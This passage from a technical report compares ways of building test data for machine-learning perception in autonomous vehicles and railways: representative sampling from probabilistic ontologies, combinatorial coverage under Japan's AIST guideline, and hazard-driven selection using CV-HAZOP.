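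These arguments support using mirrored data to decide whether to accept a component, but not to find its weaknesses. Zhao expects representative tests to uncover fewer new faults than tests designed to provoke failures.

### From an ontology to a probability for each cell

Wiesbrock's method starts with an *ontology*, a structured description of the things that can occur in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. A railway ontology includes tracks, signals, weather and vehicles. Each property has a limited number of classes. Wind, for example, can be calm, weak, moderate or strong. A cell combines one class from every property, and every situation in the ODD belongs to exactly one cell. Wiesbrock also calls a cell an *abstract test case*, because it describes a kind of situation without giving exact values.

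The next step is to assign each cell a probability. If three in seven animals are dogs and a third of the dogs are black, black dogs make up 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7 of the target distribution, so about one test image in seven should show a black dog. An ontology with such probabilities is called a *probabilistically extended ontology*, or PEON.

For a few cells, engineers can write down the probabilities by hand. For more, they usually use a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows lead from each factor to the factors that depend on it. Every factor has a table with the probability of each of its classes, given the factors that lead to it. These tables grow quickly. If temperature has five classes and depends on four seasons and seven times of day, its table has 28 rows. The engineers must choose four probabilities for each row, or 112 in total, and the fifth follows because each row adds up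 to one. Anyone who later splits "cold" into two classes has to revise all 28 rows.

Wiesbrock considers such tables impossible to maintain for a complete ODD. In his method, engineers enter simpler information, and software calculates the tables of the Bayesian network from it. They enter the *marginal distribution* of each attribute, which is how often each value occurs regardless of the other attributes (in the DENSO example, 70% fine and 30% rain, and 60% day and 40% night). They also enter a short description of each dependency, such as a rule or a curve.

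### The weather model

Wiesbrock begins his weather model with rainfall, visibility, wind and the position of the sun. These variables depend on one another. Heavy rain reduces visibility, snow is more likely when the winter sun is low, and fog is more common in the morning than at midday. If arrows between the variables represent these dependencies, they could form cycles, which a Bayesian network does not allow. He therefore adds season, time of day and temperature as common influences, which lets him draw the arrows without cycles.

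The next step is to specify the marginal distributions. Each season has a probability of 25%. Wind speeds in Germany follow a Weibull distribution, so an engineer enters its parameters and the software calculates the share of each wind class. If someone moves the boundary between moderate and strong wind, the software recalculates the shares.

The simplest dependency is a rule: it does not snow when it is warm. One of Wiesbrock's illustrations gives temperature the shares 5% very cold, 15% cold, 40% chilly, 30% warm and 10% hot. Assume that it snows 5% of the time, a figure invented here. The software sorts the temperatures into two groups and looks for shares that fit both the totals and the rule:

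| | Cold or very cold | Chilly, warm or hot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| No snow | 15% | 80% | 95% |
| Total | 20% | 80% | 100% |

A *coupling* of the two marginal distributions is any way of filling in the inner cells that gives the prescribed totals. Treating snow and temperature as independent gives one coupling, but it puts 4% of all situations in the impossible cell, so four out of five snowy test cases would be in weather too warm for snow. Only the coupling shown satisfies the rule. The software then divides the 5% for snow between the two cold classes in proportion to how common they are, which gives 3.75% for cold and 1.25% for very cold.

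A *functional dependency* is less strict. Temperature tends to rise towards midday and fall afterwards, so the engineer draws a curve that peaks at midday. Real temperatures don't follow the curve exactly, so the software selects, from the couplings that match the known totals for temperature and time of day, the one that stays closest to the curve on average.

This is an *optimal transport* problem. Wiesbrock gives the example of bakeries that each produce a fixed number of loaves and shops that each sell a fixed number, where the task is to find the delivery plan with the lowest transport costs. In the weather model, times of day correspond to bakeries and temperatures to shops. For each pairing of a time with a temperature, the gap between that temperature and the curve replaces the transport cost.

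The closest fit usually follows the stated dependency too strictly, since some middays, for example, are cold. Engineers can therefore add noise through a parameter, β. A large β keeps the combinations close to the stated dependency, and lowering it moves them towards independence without changing the totals.

The choice of β can matter a great deal. Imagine that the engineers of the DENSO example know only the totals for rain and night, and that rain is more common by day. Wiesbrock's formula then gives the following shares of rainy nights:

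| Noise | Share of rainy nights |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| β = 1 | 3.8% |
| β = 0.2 | 10% |
| Complete (independence) | 12% |

Only the third setting reproduces the DENSO share. Wiesbrock suggests choosing β so that the correlation in the model matches the correlation in observed data, which requires observing how often rain and darkness occur together. Engineers who guess β are also guessing the share of rainy nights. The short description makes a wrong guess easier to find and correct, but it cannot replace the missing observations.

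Once the couplings are complete, the software converts them into the tables of a Bayesian network and draws the values for each test case in the order of the network's arrows. It draws a season and a time of day, then a temperature that suits both, then precipitation that suits the temperature. After many draws, each combination's frequency is close to its probability in the model.

### Tracks, signals and concrete test cases

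The track model begins with the type of line, which can be urban, regional, freight or high-speed. In Wiesbrock's example, 10% of lines are urban and 40% are freight. A track has between three and seven sections, with each number equally likely. Each section has a length class, a curvature class and a direction, which is equally likely to be left or right.

High-speed lines usually have long, nearly straight sections, and urban lines have short, curved ones. Both the line types and the section classes have a natural order, so the engineer only has to mark the dependency between them as "linear". The software then makes long, straight sections more likely for lines near the high-speed end of the list.

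An abstract track might have five sections, the first short and curved to the left, the second long and almost straight. To make it concrete, the software randomly picks an exact length from the range for "short" and an exact radius from the range for "curved", with all values in a range equally likely. It then joins the sections with clothoids, curves that tighten gradually, as real railway curves do.

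Signals are added in the same way. The example has four types of signal, and each scene contains three of them, chosen at random. Every signal has a state and a position, given by its distance along the track, its distance to the side and its height. The distance along the track is uniformly distributed because the moving train encounters signals at all distances. The scene also contains stations, woods, crossing roads and cars. If an abstract test case describes a vehicle as "fast", meaning 50 to 150 km/h, the concrete one might give it a speed of 87 km/h. A simulator can then turn the scene into images for the component under test.

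The track alone has about 34 billion cells, because it has seven sections and each can take 32 forms (four length classes, four curvature classes and two directions). No test can cover them all, but a random sample from the model can still estimate the overall failure rate, much as an opinion poll can estimate a vote without asking people of every combination of age, job and home town.

Under the DENSO proposal, the diagram can also serve as the specification that customer and developer agree on. Wiesbrock wants training data to match the proportions of operation as well. Cappi and colleagues allow a team to over-represent difficult situations in training data, which seems the better rule because a network needs enough examples of a rare situation to learn it.

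So far, the railway model shows that engineers can write down such a description and draw test cases from it, but many of its proportions are placeholders. Wiesbrock notes that the number of signals could depend on the type of line and that cars slow down before a crossing, but he models neither. A railway research project used a rudimentary version to produce test scenes for an object detector in simulators. From experiments with two labelled image datasets, COCO and PETA, Wiesbrock also concludes that even rough probabilities give more accurate results than a combinatorial selection, which weights all values about equally. He plans next to test the approach thoroughly on a concrete AI system and compare it with conventional methods. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) acknowledge in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* that building such a model is complex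 and takes a lot of time.

### How finely to divide the environment

A cat can be spotted, striped, plain or black, and each of these classes could be divided further. Testers of conventional software use the *uniformity hypothesis* to decide when to stop dividing. Wiesbrock and Großmann explain it with a car's brakes. If testers divide speed into the ranges 0–5, 5–30, 30–80 and 80–200 km/h, they assume that the result of a test does not depend on which speed they choose within a range, so a test at 35 km/h also stands for one at 72 km/h.

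For learned components, Wiesbrock requires samples from the same cell to have the same probability of failure, rather than the same result. Engineers should keep dividing cells until this is likely to hold. The rainy-night cell in the shuttle example would violate the requirement if the detector missed 6% of pedestrians on lit streets and 18% on unlit ones. The engineers should then add street lighting as an attribute.

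The hypothesis that the failure rate is constant within a class matters because the software chooses exact test values without knowing how often they occur. Suppose a detector misses 1% of obstacles when a train travels below 100 km/h and 3% above that speed. If test speeds are drawn evenly from the class "fast", which covers 50 to 150 km/h, half of them lie above 100 km/h and the measured miss rate is 2%. If fast trains spend 90% of their time below 100 km/h, the miss rate in operation is only 1.2%. If the failure rate were constant across the class, the choice of speeds would make no difference.

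Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly achieve such a division systematically with realistic resources. He recommends making the model of the environment as fine as possible, since any approximation is better than none. That is reasonable advice for improving a model, but it does not show when the model is good enough for a safety claim. A team can compare failure rates within a cell, as in the street lighting example, but each comparison needs enough test items on both sides and can only use recorded attributes.

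Even a finer division may never make the rate constant. Zhao points out that two images can look identical to a person and still lead a network to different answers. Text can have the same effect. In an older experiment that he cites, the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. These results show that inputs in the same cell can carry very different risks, although they do not measure how often such variants occur in use.

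Zhao proposes modelling the variation inside a cell as well, by describing which variants users produce and how often. This requires a weaker assumption than the uniformity hypothesis, because the failure rate may vary within a cell as long as the test items vary in the same way as the operational data. Randomly chosen recordings from real trips meet this condition without any model, provided that the trips are representative. Simulated scenes do not, so the uniformity hypothesis matters most for the kind of test data that Wiesbrock's method generates.

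### Groups hidden by the average

A component can meet its overall requirement and still fail one group of people far more often than another. In Wiesbrock's example, a system may miss at most one in 100 million people on the track. It misses one in 10 billion people with light skin but one in 50 million with dark skin, a rate 200 times as high. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly one in 100 million, and he counts the requirement as met. He rejects this outcome and cites the German constitution's ban on discrimination.

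His solution is *conditioning*, which means restricting the target distribution to one group and rescaling the remaining shares so that they add up to 100%. For a group G and any other combination of attributes A, the rescaled share is:

P(A given G) = P(A and G) / P(G)

The same formula works for any condition. In the DENSO table, fine nights are 30% of operation and rainy nights 10%, so a test of the detector at night would contain 30/40 = 75% fine nights and 25% rainy ones. In the railway example, the team tests separately for people with light skin and people with dark skin. Each test uses that group's proportions of weather, tracks and clothing, and the system must meet the limit in both.

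This improves on a 2024 proposal by Wiesbrock and Großmann, who translated the demand that skin colour should play no role into a test set with equal shares of all skin colours. The newer example already has equal shares, but the average still does not show the difference.

Separate tests require a lot of data when the limit is strict. To show with 95% confidence that a system misses at most one in 100 million people, a team needs, for each group, about 300 million independent test cases with no misses. In practice, the team would have to simulate these cases, and the images would have to be realistic for each group. Separate tests also work only for groups that the ontology contains. If nobody included wheelchair users, the average still obscures their failure rate.

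### Rare and dangerous conditions

A mirrored test set contains few items from rare cells, however dangerous these are. If one in 10,000 pedestrians the shuttle meets is lying on the road, the test set of 12,000 pedestrians from the previous section would contain about one such person on average, and with a probability of 30% it would contain none. A detector that missed every person lying down would have an overall failure rate only 0.01 percentage points higher, so the shuttle could pass the test and still run over someone lying on the road.

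Wiesbrock writes that "less frequent cases require less testing than normal situations". This is correct for estimating the overall failure rate, because a cell with a tiny share of operation can hardly change it. Safety also depends on the consequences of failures. Zhao notes that frequent harmless errors can make a system unreliable without making it dangerous, and that evidence of reliability complements a safety argument but cannot replace it. A detector can also be reliable overall but dangerous if its few failures are fatal.

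The team can also use conditioning here by building a separate test for people lying on the road, with several hundred cases in the proportions of weather and light in which such people occur. The complete collection then no longer mirrors operation, although each test mirrors its own part of it. The team cannot tell from the operational proportions which rare cells need a separate test. Pedestrians in yellow raincoats may be as rare as people lying on the road, and only an analysis of possible harm gives a reason to test one group more than the other.

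## The view that test data should cover every relevant combination of conditions

Other engineers are concerned about the gaps in a test set that mirrors operation. They want test data to be complete, meaning that it includes every relevant combination of conditions, whether that combination makes up 40% of operation or 0.01%.

One reason is that two conditions together can raise the failure rate by more than the sum of their separate effects. In the four-cell example, which uses invented failure rates, darkness alone adds 2 percentage points to the rate on fine days and rain alone adds 3, but together they add 13. This could happen because wet asphalt reflects headlights, which interferes with the camera only when it is both dark and rainy. A team that tested darkness and rain only separately would miss this effect.

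In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that failures in several kinds of conventional software came from combinations of relatively few conditions. If no failure needs more than n conditions, testing all combinations of n conditions is almost as good as testing everything. Their evidence comes from programs that people wrote and may not apply to neural networks.

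Another reason is that nobody knows well how often each combination occurs. With the same totals for rain and night, Wiesbrock's method gave anything from 0% to 12% rainy nights, depending on the noise setting. A team only has to know that rainy nights occur to put them on a list of required conditions.

Finally, a random sample can easily leave out a rare condition, which then goes untested. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is lying on the road, a team must draw about 30,000 pedestrians at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. A team that sets out to cover every relevant condition can stage the scene with a dummy in an afternoon.

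### Covering pairs instead of cells

Ten attributes with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and no team will collect an image for each. Software testers solve this problem with *combinatorial testing*, which requires only combinations of a few attributes at a time. A test set has *pairwise coverage* if, for every two attributes, each pair of their values occurs in at least one test item. *N-wise coverage* requires the same for every n attributes. If a set contains only some of the required combinations, its coverage is the share it contains.

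Ten attributes form 45 pairs of attributes, and each of these has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in all. Every image has a value for each attribute, so it covers 45 of the 720 at once. At least 720 / 45 = 16 images are therefore necessary. The same calculation works for larger combinations:

| Coverage | Combinations required | Combinations in one item | Smallest conceivable test set |
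|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 720 | 45 | 16 |
| 3-wise | 7,680 | 120 | 64 |
| 4-wise | 53,760 | 210 | 256 |
| All ten attributes | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 |

The last column gives lower limits, and a team often needs more items. For example, 16 items cannot cover every pair of values for ten attributes with four values each. Every pair would have to occur exactly once, so each value would occur in four items. Any given item would then share its value of each attribute with three other items. These groups of three could not overlap, because two items that share two values contain the same pair. Ten attributes would therefore need 30 other items, and there are only 15.

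Sixteen images are enough for five attributes, however, and the team uses this to build a solution for ten. It groups the attributes into five couples and numbers each attribute's values from 1 to 4. In the first 16 images, both members of a couple always have the same number, which covers all pairs of values between different couples. Another 16 images cover the pairs within couples. Together, the 32 images cover every pair of values in a grid of a million cells.

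A smaller example shows what this leaves out. Three attributes with two values each have eight cells, and four test items cover all twelve pairs of values:

| Item | Time | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Fine | Standing |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Lying on the road |
| 3 | Night | Fine | Lying on the road |
| 4 | Night | Rain | Standing |

The set contains rain at night, a person lying in the rain and a person lying in the dark, but not a person lying on the road on a rainy night. If the detector fails only when all three conditions coincide, this test will not reveal the failure.

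### What the AIST guideline requires

Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) has turned the demand for completeness into a procedure in its voluntary guideline on the quality of machine-learning systems. The current fourth edition, *機械学習品質マネジメントガイドライン* (2023), exists only in Japanese. The web page of AIST's *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* lists the English translation as "to be published", so readers of English have to use the third edition, from January 2023. The *Data quality management guidebook* (May 2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), devotes an appendix to the fourth edition.

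Four of the guideline's quality properties concern the choice of data. The first is *sufficiency of problem domain analysis*, which means that the team has found the attributes that matter. AIST warns that if the team overlooks one, almost no later step will expose the mistake before the complete system runs in its real environment. The team cannot list everything, because if it could describe every situation in full detail, it could write a conventional program and would not need machine learning.

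AIST therefore ranks the candidates. Differences that change the required output come first, followed by differences mentioned in the specification and conditions likely to impair performance, such as weather or backlight. Differences that people cannot put into words, such as all the ways of writing the digit 8, come last. For these, a large random sample works better than a list. The team also has to separate rare combinations from impossible ones, so that people can later tell whether a gap in the data is a fault. In Tokyo, for example, snow is rare in winter but the system must cope with it, while the team can rule out snow in summer.

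The second property determines which combinations the data must contain. Older documents call it *coverage for distinguished problem cases*, and the current edition calls it *sufficiency of data design*. If there are no more than 10 to 20 possible combinations, the team uses them all. With ten or more attributes there can be 10,000 to a million, and the team then selects smaller combinations, which AIST calls cases. One image can belong to several cases. A red light in the rain by day counts towards "rain by day", "red light by day" and "red light in rain". How many cases the team needs depends on the level of quality required:

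| Level | Combinations that the data must contain |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each main risk factor, known combinations of risk factors, and serious risks combined with important differences in the environment |
| 2 | In addition, each especially important risk factor together with every value of every other attribute |
| 3 | All combinations required by a criterion such as pairwise or 3-wise coverage, which the team chooses according to use and risk |

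Level 2 requires less than full pairwise coverage. If rain is the only important risk factor among ten attributes with four values each, the team needs 9 × 4 = 36 pairs, compared with 720 for full pairwise coverage. At level 3, the team chooses the criterion and has to justify it. For its three highest classes of safety risk, AIST says only that it will consider what to add to level 3, so the rules for the most dangerous components are still unfinished.

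The third property, *coverage of datasets*, is that each case has enough data and enough variety. A thousand images of rainy nights are of limited use if all of them show motorways. At level 2, the team must check that none of the attributes that do not define the case, such as road type in this example, is badly skewed. If the team cannot find enough training data for a rare case, it may relax the requirement, but it must record that tests of the complete system have to make up for this.

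The fourth property is *uniformity of datasets*. AIST uses this to mean that the data match real-world frequencies, not that every case appears equally often, so it is the same as representativeness. AIST acknowledges that it can conflict with coverage. If a team wants 100 training examples of an event that happens once in a million cases, and wants all other data in proportion, it needs 100 million examples in total. Where avoiding harm matters most, AIST lets the team give the rare case extra weight in training. Where average performance matters most, pursuing detailed coverage may be a mistake, because extra training on rare cases can make the component worse at common ones.

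That last argument applies only to training data. Extra test images of a rare case cannot make the detector worse, and a team that knows how often each case occurs can still calculate the overall failure rate from the results for each case.

### The guideline applied to street images

AIST's *Reference Guide to Machine Learning Quality Management* (2022) applies the four properties to several fictional products. One is an automated car's camera system, which recognises objects and classifies the driving situation. Its developers use BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 street images from driving videos, because it is the only dataset they compared that has both weather labels and boxes around the objects.

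The developers list the attributes they want, then compare them with the labels they have. They merge "city street" and "residential" into one type of road, and "overcast" and "partly cloudy" into one type of weather. They calculate brightness from the pixels. The labels show whether an image contains a pedestrian, but not whether that person is on the road or the pavement, and they don't cover obstacles or the state of the road surface. Annotators add these details by hand to 10,000 images. Heat haze was on the original list, but the data set has no label for it, so the developers judge it very unlikely and delete it.

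The deletion reverses the procedure that Kuwajima and colleagues proposed, in which the specification determines the data. It also raises the measured coverage without adding any images. Deleting heat haze may be harmless for a car driven in a mild climate, but the list must include it for a car driven in a desert.

The guide demonstrates the counting on about 2,000 of the images, using seven attributes: lighting, road type, road surface, traffic signal, pedestrian, obstacle and weather. The attributes have three to six values each, 34 in total, which gives 54,000 combinations. That is about 26 combinations for every image, so the developers count pairs of values instead. The seven attributes form 21 pairs. The guide reports 542 value pairs, but the values it lists give 492.

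For one of the 21 pairs, lighting and traffic signal, AIST prints the counts:

| Lighting | No signal | Green | Red | Yellow | Not sure or undefined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 626 | 326 | 78 | 8 | 42 |
| Low | 375 | 345 | 77 | 11 | 42 |
| High | 70 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 7 |

In the guide, "not sure" and "undefined" are separate values, which makes 18 combinations, 16 of which occur at least once. Coverage for this pair of attributes, as defined above, is therefore 89%. This figure is hard to interpret because "undefined" describes what an annotator knew rather than a condition on the road. The test data needs an image of a yellow signal in bright light but not one of an undefined signal in bright light, yet both combinations count equally toward coverage. The percentage also does not show that the system would be tested on only four red lights in bright light, when a low sun may be shining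 on the lamp.

The developers then list eight pairs of values as impossible. Two combine rain or snow with a dry road, and the other six put a traffic light, a zebra crossing or a pedestrian on a highway. However, six of the eight pairs occur in the data. The percentages in the guide correspond to 28 images with a traffic light on a highway, seven with a crossing and two with a pedestrian on the carriageway. AIST suggests that such images may be mislabelled, and that the developers can correct the labels or exclude the images.

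Some of these exclusions are unsafe. A driver whose car has broken down may well be walking on a highway, and a detector that misses this person at high speed will probably kill them. If the operational design domain (ODD) includes highways, the two images are the only evidence in the set on one of the ODD's most dangerous situations. When an image contradicts the list of impossible combinations, either the label or the list may be wrong, and somebody has to look at the image to find out which.

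Because checking all pairs is laborious, the developers concentrate on combinations they consider risky. They choose eight pairs, such as rain at night, and four triples, and want at least 100 images of each. Six of the pairs and all four triples come from the same four conditions: an ordinary street, rain, night and a pedestrian on the road. The list includes every pair and triple of these conditions but omits all four together, the situation the shuttle's detector most needs to handle.

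When a combination has too few images, AIST proposes taking more frames from the original videos. For example, if water on the windscreen blurs an image, the developers add the frames from one second before and one second after. Forty such images would become 120 and pass the threshold. But the three frames are near-duplicates, so the threshold should count separate drives or pedestrians instead of images.

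To check uniformity, the developers compare their 2,000 images with a second set of about 6,000. Low light accounts for 42% of the first set and 35% of the second, and the developers can decide how large a difference to accept. The comparison is reliable only if the second set shows the expected distribution, and AIST simply assumes that it does. For a real product, AIST recommends using data from the actual operating environment.

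### Finding out what a data set contains

Counting combinations requires labels, and a fleet of test cars records far more than people can label. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the self-driving vehicle developer Nuro, presents a model that labels scenes automatically. The data are 90,000 scenes of 5 to 15 seconds from an operational fleet. For each scene, the model predicts which of 68 types of conflict occur, such as a vehicle turning across another's path. The types come from a large American study of everyday driving.

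The researchers first used 8,000 labelled scenes to train a large model that processes both images and text, then used that model to label 80,000 more scenes. They then trained SCOUT, a much smaller network, to reproduce those labels. SCOUT uses the intermediate results that the car's own perception software has already calculated, so it does not process the video again.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per scene |
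|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 69.4 seconds |
| SCOUT | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 7.3 seconds |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, with a maximum of 1. A person needs 10 to 15 minutes per scene, so the whole collection would take at least 15,000 hours. At the speed that Yildiz and colleagues report, SCOUT would need about 180 hours on one graphics processor.

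The accuracy figures are less certain than they look. The paper describes the 2,000 scenes used for checking as labelled by experts, but it also explains that a largely automated program produced the labels and the researchers treated them as human ones. The scores therefore mainly measure how closely two models' outputs match a third program's.

In a coverage check, false alarms are more dangerous than missed detections because they make a missing condition look present. SCOUT's precision is 0.79 for conflicts involving turning vehicles, so about one in five of the scenes it reports does not contain the conflict. This hardly matters for a type with hundreds of scenes. If SCOUT finds a rare type only once or twice, someone should watch those scenes before the team counts that type as covered.

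SCOUT also measures something narrower than pairwise coverage does. It records which conflicts occur, but not whether they occur at night or in rain, or whether the car handled them well.

### What a complete test set leaves open

A single test item covers a combination of conditions but gives almost no information about the failure rate under that combination. A detector that misses 40% of the people in one combination still has a 60% chance of finding the only one in the test. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 15%, a team needs 19 independent, randomly chosen people from that combination and no misses.

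*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) proposes a measure that works like n-wise coverage, except that engineers weight each combination by its importance. To check a pair of attributes, the team ignores all the others and counts the items for each pair of values. Coverage is complete only if every count at least equals the pair's weight. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary pairwise coverage. Ten attributes with four values each have 720 pairs of values, and each item covers 45 of them, so with a weight of 100 throughout, the test set needs at least 720 × 100 / 45 = 1,600 items. The researchers' prototype, which generates test cases for an object detector in automated driving, showed that the calculation is feasible, but not that such test sets uncover more failures.

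Requiring more test items for each pair of values does not ensure that larger combinations are covered. In the same example, each pair occurs in 4⁸ = 65,536 different cells, so 100 items containing that pair cover at most 100 of them. If the detector fails only when a third condition is present, and that condition occurs in a quarter of the 100 items, the team will see about 25 failures and can look for the cause. If the failure needs three further conditions, each with the same frequency, only one or two of the 100 items will show it, and the team may dismiss them as chance. Moving from pairwise to 3-wise coverage raises the minimum number of items from 16 to 64, and the extra items are easy to produce in a simulator but hard to collect on the road.

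Coverage also depends on which attributes are listed. Notes in AIST's guide point out that the labels in BDD100K include neither objects lying on the road nor uphill and downhill stretches, which limit the camera's view ahead. According to the notes, the car would therefore fail to meet its safety goal, and even 100% coverage of the listed attributes would not reveal the problem.

A covering set also gives no estimate of the failure rate in use. In the four-item table above, half the pedestrians are lying on the road, a far larger share than in real traffic. Wiesbrock's experiments with combinatorial selections illustrate this weakness, but they are an argument against completeness only if a team uses the covering set to estimate a rate.

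Supporters of completeness can reply that coverage is a minimum that a test set must meet in addition to a statistical requirement. EASA sets separate objectives for completeness and representativeness. The shuttle team could draw its 12,000 pedestrians in the proportions found in operation, identify which pairs or triples of conditions are missing, and collect those. It would report the added items separately so that they do not distort the estimate of the overall failure rate. If the detector then misses the one person lying on the road on a rainy night, the team has a reason to collect many more such scenes, even though the overall rate has hardly changed. The team would still not know how often the detector misses people in those conditions if it found this one.

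## The view that test data should be concentrated where failures do most harm

Some safety engineers want most of the test data to cover situations in which a failure would do the most harm, because neither pairwise coverage nor a mirrored test set measures how many people the system will injure, or how badly. Pairwise coverage counts a pedestrian on a sunny afternoon and one on a dark, wet street equally, and a mirrored test set counts them by how often each occurs. One reason to focus on harm, given by Kuwajima and colleagues, is that worst-case performance matters more than average performance in a safety-critical system.

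### Weighing failures by their consequences

In the running example, let a failure count 1 in either daytime cell, 2 on a fine night and 4 on a rainy night. These weights are invented. The expected harm in a cell is its share of operation times its failure rate times its weight:

| Cell | Share of operation | Failure rate | Weight | Harm per 1,000 inputs | Share of harm (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
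| Fine day | 40% | 2% | 1 | 8 | 8% |
| Fine night | 30% | 4% | 2 | 24 | 24% |
| Rainy day | 20% | 5% | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Rainy night | 10% | 15% | 4 | 60 | 59% |
| All | 100% | 4.5% | | 102 | 100% |

Rainy nights account for 10% of operation and a third of the failures, but 59% of the harm. A detector that fails less often can therefore do more harm. Suppose a new version fails on 1% of inputs on fine days, 3% on fine nights, 3% on rainy days and 20% on rainy nights. The overall failure rate falls from 4.5% to 3.9%, but the harm per 1,000 inputs rises from 102 to 108.

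*A single street scene can show the same conflict.* In an example from *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), a detector finds five of nine objects and makes no false detections, so its precision is 100% and its recall 56%. The paper's proposed safety score is zero because one of the missed objects is a cyclist whom the car could kill. Common benchmarks can hide such cases. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) criticises the pedestrian subset most widely used to compare detectors because it can leave out people in great danger, such as someone standing directly in front of the car.

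The 59% is limited as a guide to collecting data because it depends on the failure rates the test is supposed to measure. Before the test, the team knows at most the shares and the weights. Multiplying only these gives rainy nights 25% of the total and fine nights 38%. To justify concentrating on rainy nights, the team needs a reason to expect the detector to do badly there, which a hazard analysis may provide.

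### From a hazard to the data to collect

A hazard analysis for the shuttle might start with a collision in which the shuttle hits a person who steps out from behind a parked van. The collision happens because the detector reports the person only when the whole body is visible. Darkness, rain on the lens and dark clothing could all cause this perception failure, so engineers call them *triggering conditions*. The team should therefore record people stepping out from behind vans in each of these conditions, with different parts of the body hidden.

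The analysis also determines the distance at which the detector must recognise the person. If the shuttle reacts within half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs about 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h. A detector that recognises the person only at 10 metres passes an ordinary image test but cannot prevent the collision.

*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes earlier work that uses hazard analysis in this way to derive requirements for machine-learning perception. Under the standards, engineers must work out much of the method themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that a carmaker has already analysed the hazards of the whole vehicle. According to Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, it does not explain how to connect that analysis with the analysis of the machine-learning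 component.

### The CV-HAZOP catalogue

A team working from accidents will mainly think of conditions it already knows. To search more systematically, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015), in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted HAZOP, a hazard and operability analysis first used in the chemical industry, to computer vision. Experts divide a system into parts, list the parameters of each part, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "no", "more" or "less". They ask what each combination could mean and what could go wrong.

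For computer vision, the system includes the scene as well as the camera. Light leaves a source, passes through air or another medium, meets objects and reaches the optics, the sensor and finally the algorithm, and information can be lost at each stage. The researchers defined seven parts with 52 parameters and used 17 guide words, which gives 884 combinations. Three of the resulting entries are:

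| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Object, texture | No | The surface looks uniform | The algorithm finds no reliable matching points |
| Several objects, reflectance | Close | A reflecting object is nearer than expected | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |

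Some combinations have no sensible meaning and others have several. According to Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger in *ERCIM News*, nine experts worked on the analysis for a year, and the first version had 947 entries. By 2019 there were 1,469, according to Kuwajima and colleagues.

To use the catalogue, a team selects the entries that apply to its task and searches its test data for each. Every entry it cannot find is a rough specification for a new test item. For the shuttle, the third entry in the table means recording pedestrians reflected in shop windows and the sides of buses.

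Zendel and colleagues tried this on *stereo vision*, which calculates distances from the differences between two cameras' images. They judged 289 of the 947 listed hazards relevant and searched three popular data sets for them. The two sets of indoor scenes contained 34 and 57, and KITTI, which shows streets, contained 76, about a quarter of the relevant hazards.

They also checked whether the hazards cause errors. Evaluators outlined the affected areas in the images, and six algorithms calculated distances for them. The share of wrong pixels in these areas was between 1.05 and 2.23 times the share in the whole image, while randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same share as the whole image. The KITTI results are erratic because reflections and dark surfaces also disturb the laser scanner that measured the true distances. A team that collects difficult data can expect the same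 problem, since the conditions that make a detector fail often make it harder to establish the right answer. Zendel et al. (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, repeated the comparison with nine algorithms and again found that frames with hazards tend to be difficult.

The catalogue lists what makes vision difficult, but not how much harm each entry could cause. A pedestrian's reflection may cause needless braking, whereas underexposure may hide a real pedestrian. Kuwajima and colleagues mention *criticality coverage*, which takes the importance of each entry into account. One way to calculate it is to weight each entry by importance, then divide the weight of the covered entries by the total weight. With four entries weighted 1, 1, 1 and 7, a test set that contains only the first three covers 75% of the entries but 30% of the weight.

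In *WildDash*, Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) used the catalogue to build a data set from dashcam videos. They had too few images to test each hazard separately, so they combined the hazards into ten groups and marked each image as having none, a little or a lot of each. The task was to label every pixel, for example as road, car or person. A network's score, which measures the overlap between its labels and the correct ones, was 32.2 on images without overexposure and 17.0 on images with a lot of it. But the score was 32.8 on images with heavy blur, slightly higher than the 31.0 on images without blur. The main test set has only 141 images, so chance may explain the blur result, but it suggests that a hazard on an expert's list may not lower every model's score.

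Searching raw footage for images with visual hazards takes time. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) describes classifiers that recognise these hazards and preselect frames for people to check.

### Searching for defects

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, start from the ways in which a component can fail. In conventional defect-based testing, engineers list typical faults, such as division by zero, and look for inputs that would expose them. Sahu and Carlan call a machine-learning test set *good* if it exposes defects, and *adequate* if it exposes defects of every class that the engineers consider safety-critical. Their procedure has four steps:

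1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of pairs of conditions, and identify the kind of defect it can reveal.
2. Measure the test set. If it misses the target, collect new data.
3. Run the component on the new data. A worse result, such as a higher miss rate, indicates that the data are useful, and the team can filter out data that do not reach a chosen threshold.
4. Repeat the process with another measure to find other kinds of defect.

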